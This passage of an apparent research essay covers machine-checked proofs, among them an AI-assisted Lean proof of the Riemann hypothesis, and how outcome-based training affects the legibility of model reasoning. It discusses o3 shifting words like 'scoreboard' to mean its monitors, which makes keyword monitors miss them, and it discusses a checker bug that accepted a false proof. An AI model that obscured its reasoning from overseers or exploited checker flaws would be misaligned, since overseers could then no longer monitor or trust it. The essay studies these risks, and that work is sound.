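Mathematics offers stronger evidence for the view, because a program can check every step of a proof. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function that encodes the prime numbers. It states that

$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

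*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the best possible limit on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. He wrote a four-page note to go with it, but no paper. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a program called the kernel does this checking. It accepts any step that follows from the rules and rejects any that doesn't, however strange the proof looks to a person.

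The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities announced their "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, and human experts vet what goes into it. The communities based their confidence on four checks:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis was correct. Mathlib already contained one, from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.
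2. The code compiled. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. The code proved that statement and not an easier one. Two independent tools compared the two.
4. The proof was valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

According to its page on Lean's package site, Comparator, one of the comparison tools, takes a file with the theorem's proof left blank, a second file with the proposed proof, and a list of permitted axioms. A person who trusts the tool therefore needs to read only the theorem statement, the definitions behind it, and the list of axioms.

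Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind them and found no errors. A person reading the same code at ten seconds a line would need about 47,000 hours, or more than 23 years of full-time work.

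A proof that people can read may be much harder to check. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

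The view also correctly predicts that proofs become hard to read when only a checker's verdict counts. Alpöge said that a written version ran to 60,000 pages, after first claiming as a joke that it was more than 250,000. He also said he couldn't have produced anything readable anyway and guessed that most of the material was unnecessary, as quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean accepts a valid proof regardless of length, so he had no need to tidy it.

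A version of 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, followed on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks. A person could read it in about five weeks at ten seconds a line, but could read every line and still not understand why the argument works. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide to the original proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not yet prove any of them outright.

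Understanding can also come after checking. The German mathematician Peter Scholze still had doubts about a difficult proof of his own, so a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team checked and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze said afterwards that Lean had helped people find their way through the "thick jungle" of the argument.

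### A requirement that mathematicians had taken for granted

Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 Fields Medallists objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify it, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts will break this connection between solving problems and understanding.

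The declaration reads like a complaint about a system that met its specification. When people wrote all the proofs, whoever found one usually understood it, so mathematicians who asked for a proof got understanding too and rarely had to ask for it separately. AI has made it possible to get a proof without that understanding.

But at least one mathematician had stated the requirement. Collas (2026) quotes William Thurston, who wrote in 1994, "What we are producing is human understanding." Mathematicians knew this and still rewarded output. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that departments count papers and journals compete for results. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.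 Mathematics is therefore at least as good an example of objectives including only what can be scored as it is of people leaving the obvious unstated.

The other response came from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand, and the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen sees building on machine proofs as an extension of this practice. One weakness of this comparison is that human authors wrote each part of the classification and could explain it, whereas large parts of Alpöge's 17 million lines may never have had a human reader.

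Other mathematicians doubt that the whole profession shares the medallists' requirement. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who, equally legitimately, seek understanding in order to solve problems. Hales cares most about the reliability of mathematics, which formal checking directly improves. More than 7,200 people signed the declaration within five days, so the wish for understanding is widespread, but an AI developer who asked only Hales what he needed would get a different specification.

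### What remains for people to read

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. Somebody still has to read that statement and decide whether it says what people think it says. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3, \quad a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

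In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the author had also required $c$ to be smaller than $a$, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it even though the result is worthless.

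The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, and Mathlib already had the definitions. Other statements are much longer. Buzzard's Xena post describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of new code. In a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the essential definitions. A reader can therefore skip almost 98% of the code, but Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. Avigad, Buzzard and five other experts warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that a badly run rush to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

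People also have to check that the formal theorem matches the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. In about 38 of these cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw the two together could easily assume so. Torres also summarizes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations did not correspond to the written proof. Both proofs might be correct, but checking one does not show that the other is correct.

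Machine checking thus moves the need for legibility to the statement and its definitions. In software, it moves to the specification and the tests, as METR's reviewers showed when they rejected working code for faults that no test covered. Machine checking can save a great deal of reading. If a program checked the tax authority's 30,000 drafts each year, tax lawyers would need to read only the program's rules. But those rules would have to be legible, and a developer who rewarded a model only for drafts that passed would do nothing to make them so.

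### When nobody needs to read the result

Machine checking can replace human reading if the specification covers everything people care about, people have good reason to trust the checker, and nobody wants to learn anything from the output except that it is correct.

Specifications are often incomplete even when the proofs are sound. A tester found a way to make a program with machine-checked proofs stop working, because nobody had specified that it must keep working. Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument applies here, since people read outputs to look for what they failed to formalize. A complete specification is realistic for a theorem with well-understood definitions, but much less so for a medical decision or a contract.

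In July 2026, Lean's own checker, the kernel, accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture published by Ramana Kumar. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof passed because the kernel was missing a check. A week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving the bug report. A disproof of a famous conjecture was bound to attract scrutiny, but a false proof of a result everybody expected might have gone unnoticed for longer.

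De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that independent checkers still work if users keep them up to date, since the false proof needed two separate bugs. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is less convinced. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

Lean has since added stronger checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it is consistent if the set theory behind it is. Claude wrote both the checker and that proof under close human supervision, so con-leche is not a wholly independent check on a proof that Claude helped to find. But the Riemann proof also passed checkers that other people had written in different programming languages, and it is very unlikely that all of them wrongly accepted it because of a bug.

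One condition for replacing human reading with machine checking is that nobody wants to learn from the result. Mathematics fails this condition more often than any other. Tao (2026) made this point about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, while the main problem about them was still open. Engineers and forecasters already use the equations successfully, so the answer alone would change little for them. Mathematicians hoped that work on the problem would produce methods for further research, and Tao feared that a largely AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of such methods.

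Whether an output meets this condition depends on the reader. A number theorist who needs the Riemann hypothesis as a step in another proof can cite the certified theorem without reading its proof, but one who wants to know why the zeros lie on the critical line needs to read it. A certificate that a tax assessment is correct may be enough for the tax authority, but the taxpayer needs to see which rule the assessment is based on before she can decide whether to appeal.

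## Does legibility fall when training ignores it?

Training that rewards only results could make a model's text harder to read, leave it unchanged or make it clearer. Researchers have had evidence on this since 2017, and the outcome seems to depend on the model, the task and how they measure legibility. The case for putting legibility into the objective is much stronger if the text usually becomes harder to read.

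### Summaries and negotiations in 2017

Romain Paulus, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher, of the software company Salesforce, trained a neural network to summarize news articles. One version learned by imitating summaries that people had written. Another learned from a reward based on ROUGE, a score for how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. A third version combined both methods. Five people rated each summary of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which version had written it:

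| Training | ROUGE-1 score | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained only on the reward had the best ROUGE score and by far the worst readability. Its summaries often ended in short, broken-off sentences. Combining the reward with imitation lowered the ROUGE score by 1.29 points, but people liked the resulting summaries best.

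In the same year Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained a program to negotiate in writing over a few books, hats and balls, which the two sides valued differently. It learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against another copy of itself and earned points for the items it won. When both copies kept learning, their messages drifted from human language. Press reports that summer printed lines in which a bot kept repeating "to me". The researchers instead kept one copy fixed and had the other go back to imitating people after every four rounds of practice. This version averaged 7.1 points, against 4.2 for an opponent that had only imitated people. The researchers mentioned the drift only in passing, so nobody knows how far it went.

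The fixed partner probably helped because it had learned only from human dialogue, so an odd phrase was likely to confuse it and lose the deal. A partner that is still training can learn the odd phrase. A reader that takes part in training can therefore protect legibility even if the reward doesn't measure it. The only reader of a reasoning model's chain of thought that affects the reward is usually the model itself, and it can adapt to its own odd phrases.

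### Language drift and how to limit it

The negotiators' messages are an early case of language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes dialogue agents that "slowly lose syntactic and semantic properties of language" because they focus only on solving the task. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a recent example from the style of Anthropic's Claude models, in which "Only owners can merge" becomes "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." Some users have resorted to programs that translate such sentences into plain English.

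Grammar and meaning can drift separately, so a test of whether text looks like English can miss a loss of meaning. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) describes a game in which one program translates French into English and another translates that English into German. The reward depended only on the German, and the English became repetitive. When the researchers also rewarded English that a language model scored as likely, the drift lessened, but the English still did not reliably keep the meaning of the French, and it overused common grammatical words.

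One remedy is to return to imitation from time to time. Lu and colleagues copy the agent, train the copy on the task for a while, then have the original imitate the copy's messages, and they repeat this many times. In two games, this reduced drift and improved performance on the task. DeepSeek alternated imitation and reinforcement learning when training R1, with a similar effect on readability, although it also filtered and rewrote the imitation examples.

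The other common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the weak one in R1-Zero's training. Training then maximizes

$$r - \beta \sum_t \ln \frac{\pi(w_t)}{\pi_0(w_t)},$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi(w_t)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the word it wrote at position $t$, and $\pi_0(w_t)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to the same word. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

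Suppose the starting model would have chosen an odd word 1% of the time and the trained model now always chooses it. The logarithm is then ln 100, or about 4.6. With $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty for each odd word is 0.0046, so about 217 of them cancel the reward of 1 for a correct answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, three are enough. But the penalty applies equally to a new word that confuses readers and a new step that solves the problem, so a strong penalty may also prevent the model from learning.

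Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this on a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with competition mathematics. They measured how surprising the trained model's reasoning was to the starting model, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word):

| Training | Problems solved within four attempts | Surprise per token |
|---|---|---|
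| No added penalty, 200 steps | 55.6% | 0.129 |
| Penalty with $\beta = 0.001$ | 55.2% | 0.131 |
| Penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ | 50.2% | 0.114 |
| No added penalty, stopped at 120 steps | 53.1% | 0.114 |

The weak penalty, the usual default, made no useful difference. The strong one kept the reasoning closer to the starting model's but lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points. Stopping early kept it just as close and lowered accuracy by about half as much, though each accuracy figure has a margin of about two points. Jiao and colleagues did better by having the starting model write about half the words during training, which gave 54.9% accuracy and a surprise of 0.118. Like the fixed partner in the negotiations, the starting model had to be able to continue from what the other model wrote.

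In the unpenalized run, surprise rose from 0.114 at step 120 to 0.129 at step 200, so the reasoning became slightly less familiar to the starting model. This means the probability that the starting model typically gave the next token fell from about 89% to about 88%. Text that is less familiar to the model is not necessarily harder for a person to follow.

### The study of 14 reasoning models and its re-run

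Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* covered 14 models. Anthropic's Claude models were noticeably more legible than R1, R1-Zero and QwQ. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less legible reasoning, and harder questions reduced legibility further. When Jose cut the reasoning off where it became illegible, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggested that the models got some use out of text that people could not follow.

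The R1 experiment used the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, without the multiple-choice answers. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o scored the reasoning for illegibility, with higher scores meaning less legible. R1 averaged 4.30 and R1-Zero averaged 4.59. The small gap is surprising because DeepSeek had put a lot of effort into making R1's reasoning readable.

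A pseudonymous blogger who had read a lot of R1's reasoning and seldom found any of it illegible suspected a technical fault. Jose had not run R1 himself. He had sent his questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies hosting open models, and a company called Targon had answered them. Nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran Jose's code again with a different host, Novita:

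| R1's results | Targon (Jose) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Scores of 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No chain of thought in the re-run scored above 5. GPT-4o cited "complex chemical notation" as one reason for one of the highest scores, but a chemist might read that notation easily.

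Both hosts appear to have run R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so we need their accuracy figures to judge which was at fault. On the questions where Targon's reasoning had been worst, Targon's answers were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. If the gibberish had been a private language that made R1 more capable, the host with less of it should have done worse. A badly configured server explains both the gibberish and the errors. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 itself, so we have no perfect reference. Nostalgebraist also tried Microsoft's Azure but set it aside because its answers were often empty.

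Jose replied that the re-run was convincing and that his paper "doesn't substantiate some of its claims and conclusions with good evidence". He said he should have tested which hosts were serving the model properly. He had also heard from others that GPT-4o gave bad scores to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow, though he thought this was a smaller problem.

He thinks the results for QwQ depend less on the host, though he isn't confident of this. He still thinks that models make some use of illegible reasoning. Such text might help a model more than no text at all, even if clear text would help more. Nostalgebraist agreed this was possible, and had meant only that the gibberish did not help compared with legible reasoning.

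The 53% fall in accuracy only weakly supports Jose's second point, because cutting the reasoning off also leaves the model with less reasoning. Another researcher gave QwQ complete chains of thought and asked it for answers. The less legible chains more often led to correct answers, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for length. Jose also compared 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found very little overall relation between legibility and correctness.

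*What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and limits to using AI judges to detect it. Sullivan and Koller, writing about six months after the re-run, still cite Jose's original findings without mentioning the re-run.

### The dispute over o3's vocabulary

The best-documented case of odd reasoning is o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) compared versions of it saved during capabilities-only training, before any safety training. Early versions rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later versions used them more often, and increasingly to mean whoever or whatever might be monitoring or grading the model. The model also used "Redwood", apparently short for Redwood Research, for many things related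 to testing or deception.

These are all ordinary English words, so a reader who didn't know their new meanings could easily misunderstand a sentence that looked clear. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found them only after reading extensively by hand. A monitor that searched for "grader" would miss a sentence that called it the "scoreboard".

The finished o3 also produced strings of words with no apparent meaning, such as "vantage parted illusions", sometimes many times in a row. In an online debate, Bronson Schoen has argued that people should treat these strings separately from the changes in meaning. The repetition was much rarer before safety training, in which OpenAI had the model imitate examples that included reasoning. The changes in meaning had already appeared by then, and he thinks training on outcomes causes them by default. He compares the result to notes people write for themselves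 in a shorthand nobody else can read.

Meta observed something similar while training a coding model. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and disappeared early in training, but it could increase later if some attempts containing it happened to succeed. R1-Zero could have come to mix languages in the same way.

Nostalgebraist objects that o3 is an outlier. Models from Google, xAI, Alibaba and several other companies reason in something much closer to ordinary English, even though some are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. On this account, legibility depends largely on the reasoning a model has seen before reinforcement learning starts. If the model starts with clear reasoning, the reward will mostly reinforce clear reasoning.

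The pseudonymous researcher 1a3orn similarly regards o3's repetitive strings as a flaw that better training would remove, probably improving performance. OpenAI's later GPT-5 models show some of the same vocabulary, but 1a3orn suspects that they learned it from o3's reasoning. If so, the later models are not independent evidence.

1a3orn also examined DeepSeek-V3.2, whose reasoning becomes clipped as it goes on. The model's abbreviations often don't save tokens. "Dog" takes one token, but the model's abbreviation "Dg" takes two, and one abbreviated passage took 92 tokens when the full version would have taken 89. The model also made a Chinese spelling mistake that people easily make on a phonetic keyboard. Both details suggest that it was imitating people's hasty notes, and they are good evidence that it wasn't inventing an efficient language of its own. An inspector may still find such notes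 just as hard to read as a new language.

Much of the argument depends on what developers have not disclosed. Anthropic said it had stopped grading the reasoning of its newer models, yet its models have stayed legible, which nostalgebraist took as a sign that good starting examples are enough. Schoen suspected that there was still some pressure on the reasoning, and Anthropic's later reports of accidental exposure of the reasoning gave him some support. Similarly, he attributes R1's readability to DeepSeek's repairs and considers R1-Zero the fairer test. Nostalgebraist replies that this makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can always attribute a model's legibility to training that nobody outside the company can see. The repetition in o3 after safety training suggests that pressure on the reasoning doesn't reliably keep it legible.

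The comparison of o3's saved versions follows one model over time, so it is strong evidence that word meanings can shift during training on outcomes, but much weaker evidence that they do so by default. OpenAI says newer training runs also produced more reasoning about grading and oversight, but it has published the vocabulary analysis only for o3.

Evidence from later models is also mixed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the share for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said it was unclear how much such quirks hamper monitoring.

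ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra devised a compact algebraic notation for its notes while playing puzzle games. The notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. Astra chose which notes to carry forward, so brevity and precision were useful to it. A person who learned the notation might find the notes easier to check than prose. A more serious obstacle, reported by Fortune (2026), is that Astra's design lets it do part of its reasoning without expressing it in natural language.

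### Measuring legibility by what weaker models can use

Disputes about whether a text is gibberish depend heavily on the judge. Roytburg and colleagues avoid this by testing how well a weaker model can use the reasoning, a measure they call transfer utility. The weaker model tries to answer the question after the first few per cent of a successful chain of thought, then after a little more, and so on to the end. First-order transfer utility is its average accuracy over all these attempts:

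$$\text{FOTU} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mu(x),$$

where $X$ is the set of cut-off points and $\mu(x)$ is the weaker model's accuracy after reading the first $x$ per cent. If it is right on 30% of questions after a quarter of the text, 50% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% at the end, the score over those four points is 60%. A chain of thought scores well if it gives a weaker model something to work with early on.

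Twelve open models each answered 7,033 questions in mathematics, science and logic, producing 84,396 chains of thought. Two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, read them. More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after adjusting for length. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the twelve on transfer utility.

Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between overall accuracy and transfer utility is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models. Two of the four most accurate models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, ranked first and third for transfer utility. The models also differ in size, data and training method, so the comparison cannot show that training for accuracy made any of them less legible.

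Transfer utility is related to how well reasoning can be checked, at least in mathematics. Roytburg and colleagues inserted errors into some chains of thought and asked a small model to identify the wrong ones. The higher a model's transfer utility, the more often the small model was right when it flagged that model's reasoning as wrong, with a correlation of 0.90. In logic the correlation was 0.82, but the small model did not catch a larger share of the errors as transfer utility rose. In science the relation disappeared after adjustment for length, probably because the small model didn't know enough to recognize false statements.

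No person read any of the chains of thought used to measure transfer utility, and reading time limits people in a way that it doesn't limit a small model. OpenReasoning-32B ranked second for transfer utility and wrote 5,716 tokens on average, which would take a person roughly 17 minutes to read at ordinary speed. Gemma-3-12B ranked seventh and wrote 686, which would take about two minutes. An inspector with ten minutes for each case could not finish an average chain of thought from OpenReasoning-32B, even though its text helped the small models more.

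The study also tested two reward models trained on human preferences and one that scores reasoning step by step. Among correct answers, their scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility. Relying on such reward models is therefore unlikely to keep reasoning useful to weaker readers.

### Experiments that isolate the reward

Testing whether the reward is responsible requires training the same model in different ways and comparing the results. Sullivan and Koller did this with small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They trained each on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, either by rewarding correct answers or by having it imitate worked solutions. They ran each combination of model and method five times, for 30 runs in total.

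To measure legibility, they showed three other small models part of the reasoning without the question and asked them to guess the trained model's answer. That answer did not have to be correct, so a clear argument for a wrong answer could still score well. They also compared runs at similar accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy after reward training | Accuracy after imitation | Legibility of reward-trained reasoning relative to imitation, at similar accuracy |
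|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

For Llama and Gemma, training on the reward produced less legible reasoning than imitation did. Separate reward-trained runs of the same model were also worse at following each other's reasoning than separate imitation runs were, which suggests that their reasoning had diverged. For Qwen, legibility to outside readers did not differ between the two methods.

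Sullivan and Koller attribute the exception to what each model could already do. About two thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer instead of inventing another question. Llama and Gemma had to learn how to solve the problems. They hypothesize that a model's language drifts when it has to discover new ways of reasoning, and mostly stays the same when training only brings out abilities it already has.

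This gives some support to both sides of the dispute over o3. Drift occurred under a reward that ignored the reasoning, as Schoen would expect, and it depended on the model's state before that training, as nostalgebraist would expect. Three models are too few to separate the effect of the task's novelty from the effects of other differences between the models, such as the text they had learned from. The comparison with imitation also favors the theory of drift, because worked solutions teach a model to write clearly. Reasoning trained by reward could therefore be less legible than reasoning trained by imitation, even if its legibility hasn't fallen since the start of training.

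The paper's mathematical results are more dramatic, but they establish less than they seem to. It defines drift as the expected divergence

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right],$$

where $P$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for question $x$, and $\pi$ is the model's. Theorem 1 shows that drift has no upper limit when the reward depends only on the answer, and Theorem 2 shows that imitation does impose a limit. Neither says how much drift will actually occur. A reward that ignores the reasoning permits any amount of drift, including none.

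Sullivan and Koller state in Theorem 3 that a limit on drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach, and they conclude that developers must accept more drift if they want more capable models. But their definition of drift counts changes in the answers as well as in the reasoning, so drift can grow even when the reasoning stays perfectly clear. If people get a question wrong 10% of the time and a model gets it wrong once in a thousand attempts, that difference alone adds about 0.37 to the drift, and the total grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero.

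Sullivan and Koller reply that a change in the answers alone still counts as drift. If people's usual reasoning about a hard problem leads to a wrong answer, and a model writes the same reasoning but gives the right answer, the model's words must have changed meaning. That is true, but the model could instead write different reasoning that is correct and that people can follow, as a good teacher does. The theorem does not rule this out, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested it experimentally.

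Training on outcomes can even improve written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a model's written steps affect its answer and whether an outside checker reading them reaches the same answer. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Both also rose during reinforcement learning when the model had first learned from examples. This supports the idea that starting data matter, and it means legibility does not have to fall.

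A decisive experiment would vary the starting data and the reward separately. Researchers would teach some copies of one base model from clear reasoning and others from reasoning full of odd words, then split each group three ways. Some copies would be rewarded only for correct answers, with no limit on length, no penalty for moving away from the starting model and no way for the reward to depend on the reasoning. Others would receive the same training plus a small reward for legibility, and the rest would receive no further training. Each condition would need several runs, because drift can take a different direction each time.

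People would have to do the reading. In OpenAI's prover-verifier experiments, solutions from a model trained only for correctness became harder for people to check, so the effect can reach human readers. For this experiment, people under a time limit would look for planted errors in reasoning from before, during and after training, at matched levels of accuracy and difficulty. The two accounts of drift make different predictions for training on correct answers alone:

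| Starting examples | If drift is the default | If starting data decide |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reasoning | Readers find fewer errors as training goes on | Readers find about as many errors as before |
| Reasoning full of odd words | Readers find few errors, and fewer still later | Readers find few errors throughout |

A study can tell the two accounts apart only by using the copies that start from clear reasoning. If readers caught 80% of the errors before training and 70% afterwards, the study would need about 290 judgements of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. At ten minutes each, the judgements would take nearly 50 hours per version, and more if the same people judge several texts. University researchers could run this study on small open models, but only a large developer could repeat the training at the scale at which o3's words changed meaning.

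## Unstated requirements in software projects and AI teams

Software projects offer a way to test whether requirements go missing because nobody states them. Surveys and official inquiries have recorded what customers and users told project teams, what the teams wrote down, and how they responded. Most of this evidence predates today's AI systems, and little of it concerns legibility directly.

### A survey of 228 companies

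An international group of researchers regularly runs a survey called Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering (NaPiRE). A 2016 paper of the same name by Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues analysed the 2014–15 round, which 228 companies in ten countries completed. One person answered for each company, or for each independent unit of a large one. Respondents picked the five most critical problems in their experience from a list of 21 common ones, and marked any that had been a major cause of a project's failure.

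| Problem | Respondents who picked it | Of these, how many blamed it for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 (39%) |
| Poor communication between team and customer | 93 (41%) | 45 (48%) |
| Changing goals, processes or requirements | 76 (33%) | 39 (51%) |
| Requirements that are too abstract | 76 (33%) | 28 (37%) |
| Not enough time | 72 (32%) | 24 (33%) |

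Respondents picked incomplete or hidden requirements twice as often as they would have if they had chosen their five problems at random, when about 24% would have picked any given one. These requirements were also among the top three problems for small, medium and large companies, whether the companies planned their projects in advance or worked in short cycles. But respondents who picked poor communication or changing goals were more likely to blame those problems for a failure.

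Respondents also gave 91 causes of incomplete or hidden requirements in their own words. About a third concerned what the team had to work with, such as customers who did not understand their own business well. Another third concerned methods, and most of the rest concerned people. The most frequent causes were weak qualifications and lack of experience among the people who gather requirements, at about 9% each. Time pressure came next, followed by causes such as poor interviewing techniques and missing checks for completeness.

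The leading causes did not include customers thinking a need too obvious to mention. This doesn't refute the idea, because experienced analysts are the most likely to ask about things a customer takes for granted. One respondent could therefore have blamed inexperience, and another the customer's silence, for what went wrong in the same conversation.

The list of 21 problems did not mention legibility. The closest item was unclear or unmeasurable non-functional requirements, which concern how well a system does its work and include speed, security, ease of use and legibility. This item did not make the top ten, so at most 42 of the 228 respondents picked it, fewer than chance would predict. Such requirements may cause less trouble than others, or teams may be less likely to notice when they are missing.

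### A closer look at Austria and Brazil

The phrase "incomplete or hidden" covers both needs that customers never mentioned and needs that they stated but nobody wrote down. Kalinowski, Felderer and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements*, looked more closely at the answers from 14 Austrian and 74 Brazilian organizations. In another part of the questionnaire, respondents had rated the two problems separately:

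| Country | Agreed at least partly that incomplete requirements affected their projects | Agreed at least partly that hidden requirements did |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 10 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Brazil | 45 of 67 | 46 of 67 |

Kalinowski and colleagues argued that the similar ratings support treating incomplete and hidden requirements as one problem, since specifications are often incomplete because some requirements stayed hidden. The ratings could also be similar because respondents could not tell the two apart. A project manager who discovers a missing requirement late may not know whether the customer never mentioned it or an analyst lost the record of it.

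Nine of the 14 Austrian organizations and 31 of the 74 Brazilian ones put the combined problem among their five most critical. The Austrian share, 64%, is very uncertain. Even if the 14 had been a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be between 35% and 87%. These 88 organizations are also among the 228 in the main survey, so their answers add detail to its result but do not independently confirm it.

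The main causes in both countries were again weak qualifications and inexperience, along with a lack of knowledge of the customer's field, unclear business needs and poorly defined requirements. Of these, the lack of field knowledge best fits the idea of unstated needs. An analyst who has never watched an inspector check a tax assessment has little reason to ask about the order of the lines. But these causes were largely one group's opinions of another, since 32 of the 71 Brazilian respondents who gave their role were project managers and only two were requirements engineers.

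### What self-reports can show

NaPiRE measures what people in software organizations remember and believe about their projects. Nobody compared the answers with project records or asked the customers. The researchers chose whom to invite, and over a third of those who started the questionnaire did not finish it. In the Brazilian survey, most invitations went to organizations that had passed an assessment of their development process, so less disciplined companies were probably underrepresented.

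In self-reports, respondents can only mention hidden requirements that somebody eventually discovered. If a tax authority's inspectors silently work around drafts that are hard to check, for example, the software firm will remember the project as a success. Such omissions make the survey's figure too low. But suppliers who did not listen may claim that the customer never told them, which makes the figure too high. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

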